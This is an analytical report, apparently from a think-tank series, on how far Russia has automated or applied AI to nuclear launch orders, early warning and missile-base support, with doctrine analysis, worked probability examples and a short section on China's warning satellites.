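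The generation numbers probably exaggerate the pace of change, since each generation looks more like a moderate upgrade than a new system. Officials announced the third, fourth and fifth generations within about five years, and sending orders directly to launchers, promoted as a feature of the fifth, goes back to the 1980s.

### "Automated" but not "automatic"

These announcements describe no role for machines in deciding whether to launch. The ministry's descriptions of the fourth and fifth generations concern radio links, digital messages and electronic components, which belong to the second of the four levels of automation, the transmission of orders. Defense One's *Russia Is Accelerating Its Own Link-Everything Network* (2021) calls automated control systems an "AI-linked concept", which could lead readers to conclude that AI handles Russia's nuclear orders. But the Russian military encyclopedia,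 as quoted in the same article, defines an automated control system as one that automates processes or functions in the command of troops and weapons, which is broad enough to include a switchboard.

At that level automation makes orders faster, gives them more routes and gets them to more units. A simple calculation shows why this matters to a military that expects to lose command posts. Suppose that an order must pass through three posts, at army, division and regiment, and that an attack leaves each with an 80 per cent chance of still working. The order gets through with a probability of

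0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51,

or about half the time. With three separate routes of this kind, at least one works with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.51)³ = 0.88.

A direct link bypasses the three posts and depends only on the sender, the link and the launcher. As with paired sensors, the 88 per cent figure assumes that failures are unrelated. A nuclear explosion that disrupted radio and satellite links together would lower it.

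A drawback of direct links is that they bypass the intermediate posts, leaving fewer people in a position to doubt an order after it has gone out. At every post that relays an order by hand, an officer could notice that something is wrong, question the order or refuse to pass it on. In the Oko false alarm of 1983, the duty officer's doubt kept the report from being treated as an attack.

Translation adds to the confusion between "automatic" and "automated". Interfax called the new equipment an "automatic combat management system" in an English report in May 2015, but called the same system "automated" ten months later. Altair's Polish report from 2011 also used the word for "automatic". A reader who has only the translation can't tell which of the two Russian words an official used.

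*Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* reports that Karakayev described the system for delivering combat orders as automated but not automatic. He also rejected the idea that advances in AI would lead Russia to give up its duty shifts, according to the survey. Oleg Shakirov, a researcher, compiled it for the European Leadership Network and published it on 13 November 2023. This account of Karakayev's remarks is therefore second-hand, and the survey's date shows only that he made them by then.

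He is the official best placed to know, and he still commanded the missile forces in May 2026. But he also has an interest in reassuring people, and nobody outside Russia can inspect the software. His wording means only that the equipment will not send a launch order until a person has entered one. If officers in Moscow sent an order and a missile left its silo without any action by the local crew, the system would still be automated in this sense, because people had acted before the decisive step. His remark about duty shifts suggests that crews will stay at their posts, but it does not specify what they must do there before a launch.

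Staff numbers offer a little support. In February 2016, when the fifth generation was supposedly about to arrive, Karakayev said he planned no cuts to the roughly 60,000 people in the missile forces, according to Space Daily's *No Plans to Reduce Russian Strategic Missile Forces' Personnel Number* (2016). But most of them guard, drive and maintain missiles, so the total is only weak evidence about launch crews.

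Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Institute of World Economy and International Relations in Moscow, feared in about 2019 that officers might come to base their views entirely on a machine's conclusions. He still expected people to assess the situation, make the decision and use the weapons. Such a system would pass Karakayev's test, because a person would act at every required point. Stefanovich also wrote that elements of AI already support management decisions in the nuclear forces, although the Russian work he cites consists of experiments in logistics and maintenance.

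### Perimeter

Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand in the West, is a Soviet-built backup for ordering retaliation if an attack destroys the leadership and the normal command system. It entered service in the mid-1980s, and Karakayev confirmed in 2011 that it was still on combat duty. Accounts agree that it uses command missiles, which carry radio transmitters and broadcast the launch order to surviving forces as they fly, but disagree about who or what decides to launch those missiles. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on command systems, said after the Cold War that a small crew in a bunker made the final decision once leaders had activated the system, sensors had detected nuclear explosions and contact with the General Staff had been lost. His account may be out of date. Ryabikhin repeats an unconfirmed report that AI software at the centre of the system monitors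 its sensors, but warns that most of what people say about Perimeter is rumour. Postol told Štandard that Russia probably has an automated system for nuclear retaliation, which could mean a system with or without a crew. In CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024), the analyst Samuel Bendett takes Perimeter's survival as a sign that Russia prefers semi-automatic systems to fully automated ones, yet Fox News called Perimeter "automatic" in its report on that work. Stefanovich holds that a human always remains in Perimeter's decision chain. But he considers a fully automated retaliatory strike technically feasible, and wrote that giving machines this authority in advance "may well return to the agenda" if strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first, deteriorated rapidly. He wrote that before Russia's full-scale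 invasion of Ukraine and before the last treaty limiting the Russian and American arsenals expired.

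## Russian doctrine and leaders' statements on machines and nuclear launch

Whether Russia ever gives machines the authority to retaliate depends on its leaders' policy as well as its equipment. The main public statement of that policy is the Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence, which President Vladimir Putin approved in June 2020 and replaced with a revised text in November 2024. *Russia’s Updated Nuclear Doctrine Isn’t a Blueprint for Weapons Use* (Grajewski, 2024) reports that Russia kept the 1999 and 2010 versions secret. Russian leaders have also discussed machines and nuclear launch in speeches, which are less formal and sometimes more revealing.

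### The two versions of the Basic Principles

Each version lists the conditions under which Russia could use nuclear weapons.

| Subject | 2020 text | November 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | Reliable information about a launch of missiles attacking Russia or its allies | The same |
| Other air and space weapons | No separate condition | Reliable information about a mass launch or take-off, and about the weapons crossing Russia's border |
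| Weapons of mass destruction | Use against Russia or its allies | Also use against Russian forces or sites abroad |
| Sites that nuclear forces need in order to respond | Enemy action against them | Much the same |
| Conventional attack | A threat to the existence of the state | A critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |
| Who decides | The president | The president |
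| AI | No mention | No mention |

Meeting one of these conditions permits nuclear use under the policy, but the president still has to choose it. This is the closest either text comes to requiring a human decision, but a president could in principle consent in advance. If Yarynich's account is right, Soviet leaders did something like that with Perimeter, since they had to activate the system before its crew could act.

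The two conditions that depend on "reliable" information matter most for automation, because they allow Russia to respond before anything has exploded. Neither version of the Basic Principles defines the word. The Russian term, *dostovernaya*, means something like trustworthy or true. Grajewski translates it as "verified", which suggests that someone has checked the information. "Reliable" is looser and would fit a computer's report with a high enough confidence score. Requiring a satellite and a radar to agree would make the standard more concrete, but the Basic Principles contain no such rule.

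The ballistic missile condition is the older of the two and most clearly permits launch on warning. It requires that the missiles be attacking Russia or an ally, so detecting a launch is not enough. A satellite can detect a missile's motor only while it burns, which for an intercontinental missile is a few minutes, and can provide only a rough estimate of where the missile is going. If "reliable" meant waiting for radar to determine the missile's path, Russia's leaders would lose much of the extra warning time satellites provide.

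No sensor can tell what kind of warhead a missile is carrying. The condition applies to both conventional and nuclear missiles and, read literally, even to short-range ones. On 19 November 2024, the day Putin signed the new text, Ukraine fired American ATACMS ballistic missiles into Russia's Bryansk region. Russia knew about the attack and didn't respond with nuclear weapons, although a computer applying the condition as written would have reported that Russia was entitled to do so.

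### What the new condition asks of the sensors

The condition on mass air and space attacks, new in 2024, covers aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and hypersonic weapons. It presents a different technical problem. Russia's warning satellites look for the heat of large rockets, and its warning radars look for objects high above the atmosphere. A cruise missile is much cooler and flies low. The horizon formula used earlier for warheads shows how much this matters. For a missile 50 metres up, it gives

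6,371 × arccos(6,371 ÷ 6,371.05) ≈ 25 km,

so a radar at ground level would detect the missile only 25 km away. At 900 km per hour, it would arrive 100 seconds later. Radars on masts or aircraft see farther, and Russia has many air-defence radars, so it would not depend on a single one. But it would have to combine what they all detect.

The time available varies far more than it does for ballistic missiles. After crossing the border, a hypersonic weapon at 6,000 km per hour would reach a target 450 km inside Russia in four and a half minutes, a cruise missile at 900 km per hour in half an hour, and a drone at 180 km per hour in two and a half hours. The condition requires information about both the launch and the crossing, which rules out nuclear use in response to bombers that take off and then turn back. Waiting for the crossing also uses up some of the warning time.

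Deciding whether an attack is a "mass" one may be harder than detecting it. The Basic Principles give no number. Officers would have to merge tracks from many radars, remove duplicates and decoys, and guess the purpose of the remaining weapons. Machine learning suits this work better than it suits ballistic missile warning. Saltini objected that real nuclear crises are too rare to train a system on, but Russia's air defences have recorded thousands of drones and cruise missiles since 2022. The new condition therefore gives Russia a reason to connect AI tools built for conventional air defence to nuclear warning. No public evidence shows that it has done so, and such a connection would be risky because a system trained on conventional raids would have no examples of a nuclear attack in its training data.

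Grajewski connects the condition to Putin's long-standing fear of a decapitating strike, one that kills the leadership before it can respond. She also notes that the 2024 text added anti-satellite warfare to its list of military dangers. This is a practical concern for Russia, which has perhaps four working warning satellites. But if one stopped transmitting, the cause could be either an attack or an ordinary breakdown.

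### Rogozin's fear and Putin's few seconds

Dmitry Rogozin, deputy prime minister from 2011 to 2018, oversaw the Russian arms industry. He told students and scientists at Tomsk Polytechnic University that he feared "man might give up the right to strike back to a machine", according to Kyiv Post's *Russian deputy prime minister fears robot-launched nuclear strike*, which relayed a Moscow Times story. He said he was not worried that Russia would give in to NATO and the Americans.

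Rogozin was talking about the fourth level of automation, launch without a human decision, in retaliation. He treated it as a future possibility, which implies that he thought people still made the decision. This is mild evidence that Perimeter could not already launch by itself. But the talk was informal, and Rogozin may not have had Perimeter in mind.

Putin has been more direct about launch on warning, or *otvetno-vstrechny udar*. In October 2018, at the annual meeting of the Valdai Discussion Club, a forum for Russian and foreign experts, he said that this was Russia's concept and that Russia would not strike pre-emptively. He said the warning system detects a launch, tracks the missile and works out where the warhead will land. Russia would fire only once it was certain it was under attack, he said, and reaching that certainty takes a few seconds.

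A computer can calculate a trajectory in a few seconds, but officers need longer to confer, compare sensor data and report to the president. Putin's version leaves out the officers' analysis that Suchkov described, probably because he was simplifying or describing only the calculation.

Putin returned to the subject in December 2022, complaining that American strategy allowed for a preventive strike while Russia's provided only for a response. He said that if the warning system reported an attack, hundreds of Russian missiles would take off and nobody could stop them, but the enemy's warheads would still fall on Russia. He was describing strategy to make a point about deterrence, so his remarks are poor evidence of how a launch would work, although out of context they could suggest that it would be automatic. They are better evidence that he wants other governments to believe Russia would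 launch before impact.

### Petrov at Valdai

Putin talked about the same subject very differently at Valdai on 1 October 2026. According to RIA Novosti's *Путин напомнил о подвиге ракетчика Петрова, спасшего мир от ядерной войны* (2026), he said that AI systems already sometimes make decisions based on their own idea of what is expedient. He accepted that people can't analyse information as fast as machines. But he argued, citing Stanislav Petrov as an example, that people have intuition and can make non-obvious decisions that sometimes turn out to be the only right ones.

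Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the Serpukhov-15 satellite control centre on the night of 26 September 1983 when the Oko system reported a missile launch from the United States. The computers identified the missile as a Minuteman-3, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *На грани ядерной войны* (2026). The system then reported four more launches. Petrov doubted the warning, told his superiors it was a false alarm and waited. The radars never detected anything. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the flames of rocket motors.

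Putin said that any algorithm would have classified the signal Petrov received as clear grounds for launch on warning, and that everything might have turned out differently if AI had been in his place.

The second half of that is reasonable. The first is wrong, or at least true only of a badly designed algorithm. A program that required a radar to confirm the satellite's report, as the American rule does, would have held the alarm back. Petrov's own reasoning can also be put into numbers. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real American attack in an ordinary hour is one in a million, that the satellites would detect 99 per cent of real attacks, and that they report a false one once in 10,000 hours. By Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence with how likely the event was beforehand, the chance that an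 alarm is real is

(0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 per cent. Suppose also that one real attack in 100 would open with just five missiles, while half of all false alarms would look that small. That makes a real attack about 50 times less likely again, or roughly one chance in 5,000. A program with these figures would have dismissed the alarm with more confidence than Petrov, who recalled thinking that the odds were about even.

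But somebody has to choose the figures, and the first one, the chance of an attack before the alarm sounds, depends on politics. No sensor measures it. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, and relations with the United States were very bad. If the chance of an attack was one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, the probability that the satellites' alarm was real would have been 91 per cent. Allowing for the small number of missiles lowers that to about one in six, which is still high. The need for a political judgment is a better argument for Putin's conclusion than the one he made, because it applies even to a well-designed program.

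A current AI model might well label a warning of five missiles as doubtful, as Petrov did, if only because people have been writing about his case for decades. That wouldn't show how it would handle a new kind of false alarm.

Petrov's is also only one case, and Putin picked the one in which a person did best. American officers responded to the false alarm of June 1980 by readying bombers, and Soviet staff themselves caused the 1978 false alarm. Petrov's case shows that an officer who doubts a warning can stop an error from being passed on, which is a good reason to keep an officer in the chain, but it doesn't show how often officers would do so.

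Russian media made the story more dramatic. Zvezda's *Путин вспомнил спасшего мир ракетчика Петрова в контексте угроз от ИИ* (2026), from the defence ministry's television channel, described a scenario in which Petrov believed the system and ordered Soviet missiles to launch. Petrov had no power to do so, since his job was to judge whether a warning was real and report it, and people far above him made the launch decision. If Podvig is right that the Soviet Union did not have a launch-on-warning posture, they might have waited for explosions even if Petrov had told them the attack was real.

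Putin's example therefore concerns the assessment of a warning, which comes before the launch order. Karakayev's assurance covers only the sending of orders, whereas Putin's argument, if Russia acted on it, would also preserve the role of the officer who first looks at the warning. Putin's argument is hard to reconcile with the automatic warning messages that Ryabikhin described.

### Limits without a definition

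In the same speech, Putin called the limits on using AI in security a question of humanity's survival (Telyashev, 2026, *Путин вспомнил историю о советском ракетчике на фоне внедрения ИИ в ВПК*). He acknowledged that AI can make weapons more effective but said it also makes future conflicts more destructive. In remarks carried by the business news agency PRIME, he said AI can and should be a tool in human hands (*Искусственный интеллект должен быть инструментом в руках человека*, 2026).

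He still expects algorithms to get more and more responsibility as the technology develops, and Life.ru's *Человек против алгоритма* (2026) reports that he was talking about military as well as civilian uses. In the reported remarks, he neither identified a nuclear task that Russia will keep away from AI nor committed Russia to keeping an officer in Petrov's position. "A tool in human hands" would cover a decision aid that recommends a launch, as long as a person accepts the recommendation.

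It is hard to tell how much weight the passage carried in Moscow. *Выступление Путина на «Валдае»* (2026), a summary of the session in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, left out Petrov but included Putin's warning that AI could lead to "digital totalitarianism" and his threat over Kaliningrad, Russia's territory between Poland and Lithuania. If anyone attacked it, he said, the question of using all Russia's forces and means would inevitably come up, and Russia would decide what form that took. *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (2026), a Reuters report in The Moscow Times, led with his appeal never to use weapons of mass destruction and quoted his warning that escalation could unexpectedly reach a "fatal point of no return".

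Putin presented himself as the leader worried about nuclear accidents at the same event where he reminded NATO of his arsenal, though the worry may be sincere. An official who wanted to resist putting AI into nuclear early warning could now quote the president, which has some influence in the Russian system even without a formal rule.

### The wider military AI drive

The Russian military is adopting AI quickly in other areas. In November 2026 Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister responsible for digital technology, told the newspaper Kommersant that AI had already become a factor in military superiority (Sotak 2026, *ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства*).

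Much of it is about Svod, a set of linked digital services that gives troops a shared picture of the battlefield, including aircraft, electronic warfare and engineering works. Units can also use it to share target data. The ministry tested it in 2025 with one of Russia's groupings of troops, the large formations fighting in Ukraine. That December, the defence minister ordered that it be introduced in all of them by September 2026. Shcherbinin said that all six groupings were using it by then, though only "to one degree or another", and that the ministry still had to add users and train instructors. He said that information security was especially important because Russia's enemy was already using neural networks and systems of several AI agents against Russian networks.

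None of this involves nuclear weapons. Svod is relevant mainly because it shows how quickly Russia can introduce such a system across its forces, in about a year from a trial to partial use everywhere, and how the ministry classifies it. Shcherbinin insisted that Svod is not an automated system for commanding troops, because it informs people and doesn't manage them. The distinction is sensible, but it makes official assurances narrower than they may sound. If the ministry gave nuclear commanders a similar system that sorted warnings and presented a picture of an attack, it could truthfully say that it had not automated command, even though the software would shape what the commanders believed.

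The way Svod's developers work is also less suited to nuclear warning. According to Shcherbinin, a soldier who finds a fault can report it by secure telephone or chatbot, and a developer corrects it and sends everyone an update. Civilian software improves the same way, through errors found in daily use, but developers of a nuclear warning system can't learn from many of the most serious errors.

### Is AI in nuclear command a leading Russian aim?

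Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military's use of AI, is the analyst most often associated with the view that integrating AI with nuclear command is a priority for Russia. In Fox News's wording, he argued that it is "on top of Russia's list". The outlet added that Russia's forces ultimately want AI to help decide when and how to use nuclear weapons.

Bendett's quoted words are milder. He said that officials repeatedly describe AI as a tool for data analysis and decision-making, so nuclear forces will be part of a larger effort to adopt such technology. He expected it to work alongside analysis by human operators. In this report's terms, he was predicting decision aids. He also said that Russian futurists and developers imagine gradually reducing human involvement to a minimum. But he was talking about the military in general, and some of those statements predate Russia's full-scale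 invasion of Ukraine, a war that has used up enormous numbers of soldiers.

His prediction that nuclear forces will take part in the general adoption of AI is plausible. Svod makes it slightly more so, since a military that uses AI widely will have more people and software to apply to nuclear work. There is much less evidence for the claim that nuclear command is the top priority. Neither version of the Basic Principles mentions AI, the best-documented projects are conventional, and the most senior official to discuss AI in nuclear warning described it as a danger. Secret plans could exist, but secrecy is equally consistent with there being none, so it can't support a ranking.

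Putin has said for years that he sees AI as a contest. Rebekah Koffler, a military intelligence analyst whom Fox News also interviewed, said he fears that Russia will lose its sovereignty if it loses. She recalled that he had compared AI with nuclear weapons and predicted that people would try to control it once they understood the danger. His 2026 speech is consistent with her account that he wants both to win the contest and to have rules for AI.

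### Can the doctrine be taken at its word?

Grajewski argues that the Basic Principles are mainly a means of manipulating opponents and that Putin would be unlikely to study their clauses before deciding on nuclear use. Vague conditions suit this purpose, because a government that doesn't know where the threshold lies has to worry about more of its own actions. She points out that the document's language on sovereignty and territorial integrity resembles what officials have said about the secret versions of 1999 and 2010. The 2024 text may therefore mark a smaller change in Russian thinking than its publication suggested.

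Events since 2020 mostly support her. Ukraine's drone attacks on two warning radar sites in May 2024 arguably met the condition on sites that nuclear forces need in order to respond. The ATACMS attack met the literal wording on ballistic missiles. Since then, Ukraine has repeatedly sent well over 100 drones across the border in a single night, which is a mass launch in the plain sense of the words. Russia used no nuclear weapons in any of these cases, which shows that meeting a condition does not automatically lead to nuclear use, though it can't show how Russia would respond to hundreds of incoming intercontinental missiles. Russia evidently hasn't programmed these conditions into a machine, and nobody could do so safely.

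Her reading also casts doubt on Bendett's. He based his work largely on public statements and Russian-language media, and both he and Koffler complained to Fox News about the shortage of trustworthy intelligence. Koffler warned that Russian government statements are often exaggerated. If Russia uses its nuclear doctrine to influence foreigners, it may well use its announcements about military AI in the same way. The reassuring statements, including Karakayev's, and Putin's story about Petrov, call for the same caution, because a government can gain from seeming dangerous to one audience and responsible to another.

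Russia's spending on early warning makes Putin's remarks on launch on warning more believable. Russia has spent two decades and a great deal of money on Voronezh radars and Tundra satellites, whose main use is to give warning before impact, and this equipment is harder to explain as posturing than statements are. The spending doesn't prove that he would launch on warning, since a president who intended to wait would also want to know what was coming.

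Grajewski accepts that the doctrine also reflects real weaknesses. Russian leaders believe that NATO is stronger, and they worry that accurate conventional weapons could now destroy targets that once required nuclear ones, including command posts and the leaders themselves. She thinks an attack on command systems could make rapid escalation, including nuclear use, more likely. The same fear gives Russia a reason to automate, because a system that can work without its leaders is more useful to them if they expect to be killed within minutes or to lose contact with their missiles.

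## Russian military research on AI for the missile forces

In Russian military journals, officers and engineers have long proposed uses for AI in the missile forces. Most of the proposals concern supplies, maintenance, communications and guarding bases, and few relate closely to the decision to launch. Oleg Shakirov collected many of them in *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. He also covered international relations journals, whose contributors write about diplomacy and arms control, and found that the two groups of experts only occasionally overlap. The people who propose a new system therefore seldom study how it might affect relations between nuclear states.

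### What counts as AI

In 1962 the Soviet Union founded an institute in Zelenograd, near Moscow, to work on neural networks for missile defence. In 1969 the defence ministry published a book by Viktor Bokarev, an engineer and colonel, who concluded that artificial reasoning would one day be feasible but faced many obstacles.

The missile forces' encyclopedia defines military AI as research on models, systems and devices that imitate human intellectual activity in warfare. Stefanovich points out that this includes expert systems, which apply specialists' stored knowledge to new cases and explain how they reached their answers. Because people supply the knowledge, expert systems are closer to fixed-rule software than to machine learning. Under this definition, a Russian author can correctly call a program AI even if it has learned nothing from data.

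Vasily Burenok, who has headed the defence ministry's leading institute for military AI, has criticised a "fashionable tendency" in Russian media and military writing to describe automated command systems with simple algorithms as AI, according to a NATO Defense College review of one of his articles. Zysk (2023) writes in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* that some Russian authors avoid this problem by separating "automation" from "intellectualization", which means adding machine learning. She finds Russia further ahead in automation than in intellectualization, having practised automation since Soviet times.

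### A supply model and an air conditioner

In 2015 A.V. Isayev and three colleagues published a mathematical model of an automated supply system for units with road-mobile intercontinental missiles. These units leave their bases and move around to avoid attack, which makes it harder to supply them, especially if an enemy is jamming their radios. Shakirov's survey attributes the proposal to the Peter the Great Military Academy, which trains missile officers, and gives these expected gains:

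| Measure | Expected improvement |
|---|---|
| Whole management cycle | 1.9 times shorter |
| Processing information | 2.8 times faster on average |
| Making decisions | 1.3 times faster |
| Chance that an order gets through nuclear explosions or jamming | doubled |

On these figures, a cycle that now takes 100 minutes would take 53. If the cycle consisted only of processing information and making decisions, the first three figures would be consistent only if processing now took about 59 of the 100 minutes:

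59 ÷ 2.8 + 41 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 21 + 32 = 53.

About 38 of the 47 minutes saved would then come from handling information faster. Ordinary automation can do much of that without machine learning.

The claim that the new system would double the chance of delivering an order implies that at most half of such orders would get through without it, since a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. But these orders are presumably about supplies, so the figure is little guide to launch orders, which have their own system.

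All four numbers are calculations. Stefanovich calls the gains estimates and does not describe a trial. The size of the gains depends on how slow the authors assumed the existing system was.

The second proposal did get a trial. In January 2018, O.V. Gaivoronsky and two colleagues presented a neural network at a space conference in Moscow, meant to predict how much longer a piece of missile equipment would keep working. Engineers would enter "diagnostic signs", presumably measurements such as temperature or vibration, and the network would calculate how much weight to give each one. Gaivoronsky's group was interested in complex systems whose parts wear out at different rates.

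The researchers tested the network in a full-scale experiment on civilian air-conditioning equipment. Stefanovich writes that the experiment confirmed the method was viable, but he gives no error rate. In his chapter of Topychkanov's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), he suggests that the network could eventually help maintain the missile forces' many old missiles and radios.

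A result from air conditioners may not carry over well to missiles. Air conditioners run for thousands of hours and often break down, so engineers can collect many examples of failure. A missile may stand in its silo for decades and never fly, so the network would have much less to learn from, and the failures that matter most might occur only in flight. The method looks better suited to the pumps, generators and cooling equipment that missile bases also need, where mistakes would be expensive but wouldn't cause a launch.

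### Eight kinds of task

In 2021 two authors, Matvienko and Uvarov, sorted the missile forces' possible uses of AI into eight classes:

1. Managing communication networks and finding the best routes for traffic
2. Protecting the information in automated systems
3. Designing security systems and telecommunication networks
4. Supporting decisions in daily work and in combat
5. Guarding fixed sites and the patrol routes of mobile launchers, using drones and robots
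6. Checking people's identity from physical features and analysing their behaviour
7. Processing sensor signals to assess the reliability of weapons
8. Data input and pattern recognition

This classification covers possible uses, not existing equipment or test results. Only the fourth class deals directly with decisions, and it also includes routine administration.

Some of the others could still affect a launch. A network that carries supply messages may also carry orders, so a fault in its routing software could delay both. If a biometric check wrongly rejects one authorised officer in 100, and two officers must act together, about two launch attempts in 100 would fail at that step. Shakirov recommends that governments study how AI in supporting systems could affect the critical ones.

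Decision support in combat is the most sensitive use. Stefanovich describes software that would assess an attack's size, source and possible intentions, predict the damage and quickly prepare a response. It could also help move forces out of danger and optimise the plan for retaliation. People would still make the decision. Sensors can help measure an attack's size and source but not the enemy's intentions, so the software would present a guess about intentions alongside measurements. Stefanovich also worries about hostile interference with the systems that supply the data. An attacker who altered the data could influence the decision without access to the launch equipment.

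He separates all this from AI on board the missiles. The Avangard, a warhead that glides through the atmosphere at very high speed, becomes surrounded by hot, electrically charged gas that interferes with signals to and from it. Better on-board software could help it steer, and AI could also make decoys behave more like real warheads. Such software would run only after a launch, so it does not affect who orders one, though articles about "AI in nuclear weapons" often discuss the two together.

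### Radar signals and the control loop

Lieutenant Colonel Andrey Zhuravlev argues that modern radars now produce more images than people can process. He wants neural networks to do this instead, because they are fast enough to give commanders a reliable picture of what is in the air.

He is right about the volume, but that is an argument for automation in general, and fixed-rule software already processes radar signals much faster than any person could. The case for neural networks is that they can recognise patterns nobody has written a rule for, such as a new type of drone among birds and decoys. That would help more with drones and cruise missiles than with ballistic missiles, whose paths follow well-known physics. A network's mistakes would also be harder to explain to a duty officer than fixed-rule software's.

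Zhuravlev's proposal is compatible with the view of Anoshko, the radar designer, that AI may do calculations but should not make decisions. It is harder to reconcile with the principle that officers should understand a warning before they pass it on.

Igor Fazletdinov, another military author, insists that no level of AI should exclude people from the control loop of nuclear weapon systems. Shakirov's survey shows broad agreement on this among Russian military scholars, and Karakayev's statement about launch orders is consistent with it. The agreement is somewhat credible because these scholars write mainly for colleagues and have less reason than officials to reassure foreigners. But "in the control loop", like Putin's "tool in human hands", would also describe an officer who simply approves what the software recommends.

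According to Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use*, some authors in the defence ministry urge caution because they think a military neural network can't copy real human thinking. They argue that it learns from a sample limited by what experts know and what official documents and manuals contain. This argument has become less convincing as a general claim about AI, because AI systems now solve problems that experts had failed to solve. It remains a reasonable objection in nuclear warning, where there are hardly any real cases to learn from. Russian authors also expect that people may hand over more of their functions to AI as it improves. Fazletdinov's rule could therefore remain formally in force while the person in the loop had less and less to do.

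### Robots that guard the missiles

The evidence of working equipment is strongest for guarding bases. Karakayev has described automated systems such as the Typhoon-M, which uses radar and optical sensors to detect saboteurs. The missile division at Kozelsk, south-west of Moscow, has remote-controlled guns. At launch sites for the Yars and Avangard missiles, the forces use a remote-controlled defence system called Dym-2, which has thermal cameras and can fire in salvos.

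In these examples a person can operate the weapon remotely, which is a fairly simple form of automation. According to the survey, Dym-2 can also operate autonomously, which might mean that it can find and track a target by itself or that it can fire without permission. If it can fire without permission, it is an automatic system in the strict sense, but it defends the site's perimeter and has no connection to the missile inside.

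The next generation of turrets, planned for Sarmat sites, would use neural networks to recognise people and objects. Developers are also trying to train such systems to tell friend from foe, which is hard at a base where guards, technicians and builders greatly outnumber any saboteurs. If a camera wrongly flags one harmless person in 1,000 and 2,000 people pass it each day, it will raise two false alarms a day, perhaps for years, before it detects a real intruder. After hundreds of false alarms, guards may start to ignore them. False alarms are also a good reason not to let the gun respond by itself.

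### The shortage of people, chips and data

Building the more ambitious systems would require skills the Russian military lacks. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar, uses Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels to assess the country's command software. It covers conventional forces, but the missile forces draw on the same pool of engineers.

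The study uses a readiness scale from 1 (basic research) to 9 (proven in use). The Russian military rates its AI for images, sound and other sensor signals at 6 to 9, but its AI for analysing text at only 1 to 3, an early experimental stage. It has no certified text tools in operation. These are Russian assessments, and the low rating is more believable because the military gains nothing by admitting it.

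Text matters because commanders spend more than 55 per cent of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents. A tool that couldn't understand reports and orders would miss much of this work and have trouble advising on anything that depended on a written plan. Zhuravlev's proposal falls in the stronger field, while combat decision support falls largely in the weaker one.

CSIS blames organisation more than technology. The state institutes that develop command systems are good at missiles and electronic warfare equipment, but they lack the people and working methods for modern software. Developers often start without knowing everything users need, partly because the institutions involved still collect this information with paper questionnaires.

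Other obstacles, according to Zysk, are the emigration of specialists, weaknesses in education and a long dependence on foreign microelectronics, which sanctions have made harder to obtain. Russia found some substitutes in China after 2014, but American export controls on China limit how much Chinese suppliers can help. In its 2019 AI strategy, Russia conceded that it was behind the United States and China. Zysk doubts that Russia can adopt military AI broadly in the short or medium term, but she also warns against dismissing its ambitions. She lists nuclear weapons and early warning among Russia's many priorities, which also include drones, logistics and cyber operations.

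The shortages would do little to stop the smaller projects. A few competent engineers could build a network that predicts pump failures, and it can run on an ordinary computer. Text analysis may also improve quickly, because Russian developers already adapt freely downloadable foreign models, including Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA. CSIS expects them to narrow the gap this way. For nuclear work, the remaining obstacles would be security certification and the lack of real cases to train on.

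### From a journal to a missile base

A journal article is weak evidence that a system exists. Between the article and a missile base, somebody has to pay for the idea, build a prototype, test it, get the military to accept it and put it into production. If each of those five steps had an even chance of success, only about 3 per cent of proposals would get through:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03.

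Official backing doesn't guarantee success, though the odds are unknown and surely vary. The ministry promised the fifth-generation combat control system for 2016, but there is still little public sign of it. A conventional command system for army units went into production by 2018, but reports from the field described unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming.

An article urging the missile forces to adopt a tool suggests that they didn't have it at the time. Articles can also lead readers to underestimate the forces' use of AI. Russia appears to have classified its 2022 policy on weapons that use AI, and it is unlikely to let an officer describe a sensitive system in an open journal. Published proposals may therefore overrepresent routine projects and ideas that nobody adopted.

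Reports of routine use are better evidence. CSIS cites reporting from August 2025 that drone units, artillery batteries and fire control crews routinely used Glaz/Groza, a program that links drones with artillery. A military academy also teaches it, and a drone school teaches it in a ten-day programme. No similar reports seem to have surfaced for the 2015 supply model or the 2018 neural network.

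## China's warning satellites and radars

China's missile warning system is much newer than Russia's, and the Chinese government says less about it. Outsiders know about it from satellite orbits, commercial pictures of radar sites, engineering journals and an annual Pentagon report.

### Satellites under another name

Since 2015 China has launched a series of satellites called Tongxun Jishu Shiyan (TJS), or "communication technology test". Most go into geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, where a satellite stays over roughly the same place. China's state space contractor said TJS-6, launched in February 2021, would mainly handle communications, television and data, according to Spaceflight Now's *China launches military satellite toward geostationary orbit*. Independent analysts noticed that illustrations of the satellite showed payloads resembling the infrared instruments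 on American warning satellites.

The TJS name seems to cover several kinds of satellite. ROOM (2023), a space magazine, lists TJS-2, TJS-5 and TJS-6 as warning satellites and TJS-1, TJS-4 and TJS-9 as satellites that intercept electronic signals. It leaves the roles of TJS-3 and TJS-7 undecided. Some analysts call the warning group Huoyan, meaning "Fire Eyes".

The Pentagon's December 2025 report to Congress, apparently still the latest edition, states without qualification that China has TJS warning satellites, but describes the newest ones with less certainty. According to a close paraphrase by the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, China "probably" expanded the system in 2024 and early 2025 by putting two more satellites with "likely infrared sensor payloads" into geosynchronous orbit.

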